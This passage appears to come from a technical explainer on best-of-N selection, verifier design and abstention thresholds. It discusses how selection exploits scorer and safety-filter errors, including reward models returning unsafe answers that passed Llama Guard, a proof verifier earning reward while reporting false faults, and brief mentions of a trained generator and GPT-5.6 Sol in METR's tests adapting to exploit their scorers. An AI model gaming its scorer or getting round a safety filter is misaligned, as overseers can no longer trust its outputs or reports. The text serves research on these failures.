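Developers can also keep an ordinary selection rule and choose the budget more carefully. Iyengar does this with a pilot set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 answers each, all labelled right or wrong. The method uses the pilot to estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier errs. It then predicts the success rate of every combination of generators, samples, verifier calls and thresholds that fits the budget, and uses the one with the highest predicted rate.

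On tasks outside the pilot, a version of this planner scored between 0.02 and 0.8 percentage points below the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets could not cover even one of its answers. The table shows how far three rules fell below the best choice when LLM judges checked the answers.

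| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar's planner | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all options equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, yet its choices lost only half a point.

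The verifier's threshold should also depend on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt lowers the success rate, so the planner uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. This scored 0.3 points below the best choice, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 2.6 points below. A version of the planner that used the same error rates for every issue scored 2.4 points below, only slightly better than the fixed threshold.

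Stopping as soon as the verifier accepts an answer also saves computation. In simulations based on CodeContests, it achieved about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Gui and colleagues use labels only to decide whether to cap N and at what value. On half of the problems, they check whether the top-scoring eighth of candidates is correct less often than average. If so, they cap N at the value that worked best on that half and test the cap on the other half. The cap did about as well as soft best-of-N, but it applies only when a scorer fails the check, whereas soft best-of-N changes the selection on every task. Both approaches need new labels when the generator changes.

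### Thresholds for returning no answer

Best-of-N can abstain by returning the top-scoring candidate only when its score exceeds a threshold. A threshold that works for one candidate is too low for a hundred, because each extra wrong candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 3 for correct ones. Suppose also that the developer accepts a 5% risk of answering when every candidate is wrong. With N candidates, the false acceptance rate must then be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/N), which gives the thresholds below. The fourth column is for a hard question on which 1% of candidates are correct.

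| Candidates | Threshold needed | Correct answers that pass | Hard question: at least one correct answer passes | Risk if the threshold stays at 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 67% | 6% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 39% | 32% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 19% | 85% | nearly 100% |

A stricter threshold rejects most correct answers, but more search finds more of them, so the system still solves more hard questions. The extra search does not raise the risk of accepting a wrong answer when a question has no correct one.

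In practice, setting the threshold is much harder. With 1,000 candidates, the verifier must accept no more than about one in 20,000 wrong answers, so a developer would need far more than 20,000 labelled wrong answers to measure the rate directly. A score must also mean the same thing on every question, which reward models trained on preferences don't guarantee. If the errors have a heavy tail, there may be no threshold high enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

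### Improving and checking the verifier

A more accurate scorer raises the limit that all these methods face, and one way to improve accuracy is to have a program do the routine checks. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) found that a language model with 1 billion parameters was poor at checking sums of several three-digit numbers, but much better when it wrote code to do the calculation. In the T1 system, the model turns each solution's calculations into code, the code is run, and solutions that don't match the result are discarded. A reward model then ranks the rest. With this system and repeated sampling, Llama-3.2 1B outperformed the much larger Llama-3.1 8B on MATH. The model can still write the wrong code, and code that reproduces a calculation doesn't show whether it was the right calculation to make.

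Proofs in ordinary language need a verifier that can find faults in an argument. DeepSeek trained one for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. Training rewarded scores that agreed with those of human experts.

The verifier can earn this reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it reports a fault that doesn't exist and misses the real one. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier measured that quality, so the figures would not reflect any errors in the reports that it failed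 to detect.

The second model, the meta-verifier, makes it safer to read a proof many times. Suppose each reading finds a real fault in a flawed proof 30% of the time and invents one in a correct proof 10% of the time. Eight independent readings would catch 94% of flawed proofs but also reject 57% of correct ones. If the meta-verifier dismissed nine out of ten invented faults and no real ones, the system would reject only 8% of correct proofs. But the meta-verifier checks only reported faults, so it can't catch a fault that every reading misses. DeepSeek's generator, which trained against this verifier, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, at gold-medal level. This is evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

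### When the added check becomes the weak point

Selection can exploit errors in a check added before the ranking, as well as errors in the scorer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that remove answers a safety filter flags as unsafe and then return the highest-scoring answer left.

The experiment used 714 prompts from tests designed to provoke harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt, Llama Guard filtered them, and one of two reward models ranked the rest. A separate classifier, which can also make mistakes, labeled the returned answer as safe or unsafe.

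| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers returned, 1 candidate | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe answers returned, 256 candidates | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe candidate had passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows split the failures with 256 candidates by cause. Both systems had the same candidates and the same filter, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers. Beaver tended to rank unsafe answers that passed the filter above safe ones, and more search gave it more of them to rank, while Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher. Testing the filter alone would not have predicted whether the failure rate would rise or fall with more search.

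A planner with a feasibility check has the same structure. In the travel example, the faulty station check let the impossible connection through, and the ranking then favoured it.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of InferenceTimePessimism that selects among the answers that pass the filter. If a share κ of those answers is unsafe, they prove that the method's rate of unsafe answers is within √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)) of κ, where C measures how far selection concentrates on a few answers and is 1 for a random pick. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the rate can reach about 11%, but it can't keep rising with N as long as C stays fixed. With Beaver, the method's rate stayed closer to that of a random pick than best-of-N's did. Relying less on a scorer is useful only where the scorer's preferences are harmful. With Skywork, the method returned 8.7% unsafe answers, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N, because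 it made less use of a ranking that happened to favour safe answers.

### Would a good enough scorer solve the problem?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) that developers should not build agents whose goal is to find the plan that an evaluator rates most highly. Such an agent gains as much from a plan that fools the evaluator as from a good one. There are so many possible plans that even an excellent evaluator will overrate some, and a more capable agent is better at finding them. Developers would then have to improve the evaluator fast enough to keep up with the agent.

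Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the result itself. It would still predict outcomes and compare plans, but it would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement. In the travel example, a traveller who wants to reach Corvale has a reason to look up a suspiciously convenient express, while a planner that pursues only the itinerary's score has a reason not to.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that giving an agent the right goals raises much the same difficulty. Developers have to judge its behaviour during training, and if they judge it wrongly, the agent may learn to care about the wrong thing. On this view, Turner's proposal moves the problem from planning to training. An agent with good goals is still subject to the optimiser's curse, because it has to choose among uncertain estimates, but it would have a reason to correct for the curse or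 stop searching earlier.

The experiments in this section address only part of this dispute because they use best-of-N, where the generator isn't optimized to exploit the scorer's mistakes and selection is limited to the answers it produces. Under that limited pressure, better scorers helped. Huang and colleagues found that the two largest reward models they tested on GSM8K still gave large gains with 8,192 candidates, and replacing Beaver with Skywork reversed the rise in unsafe answers.

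Turner's concern fits systems that can adapt to the scorer. The small generator that Tiwari and colleagues trained did so, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests. Wachi and colleagues likewise warn that their results don't cover tree search or agents that revise their plans in response to scores, and that these may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does.
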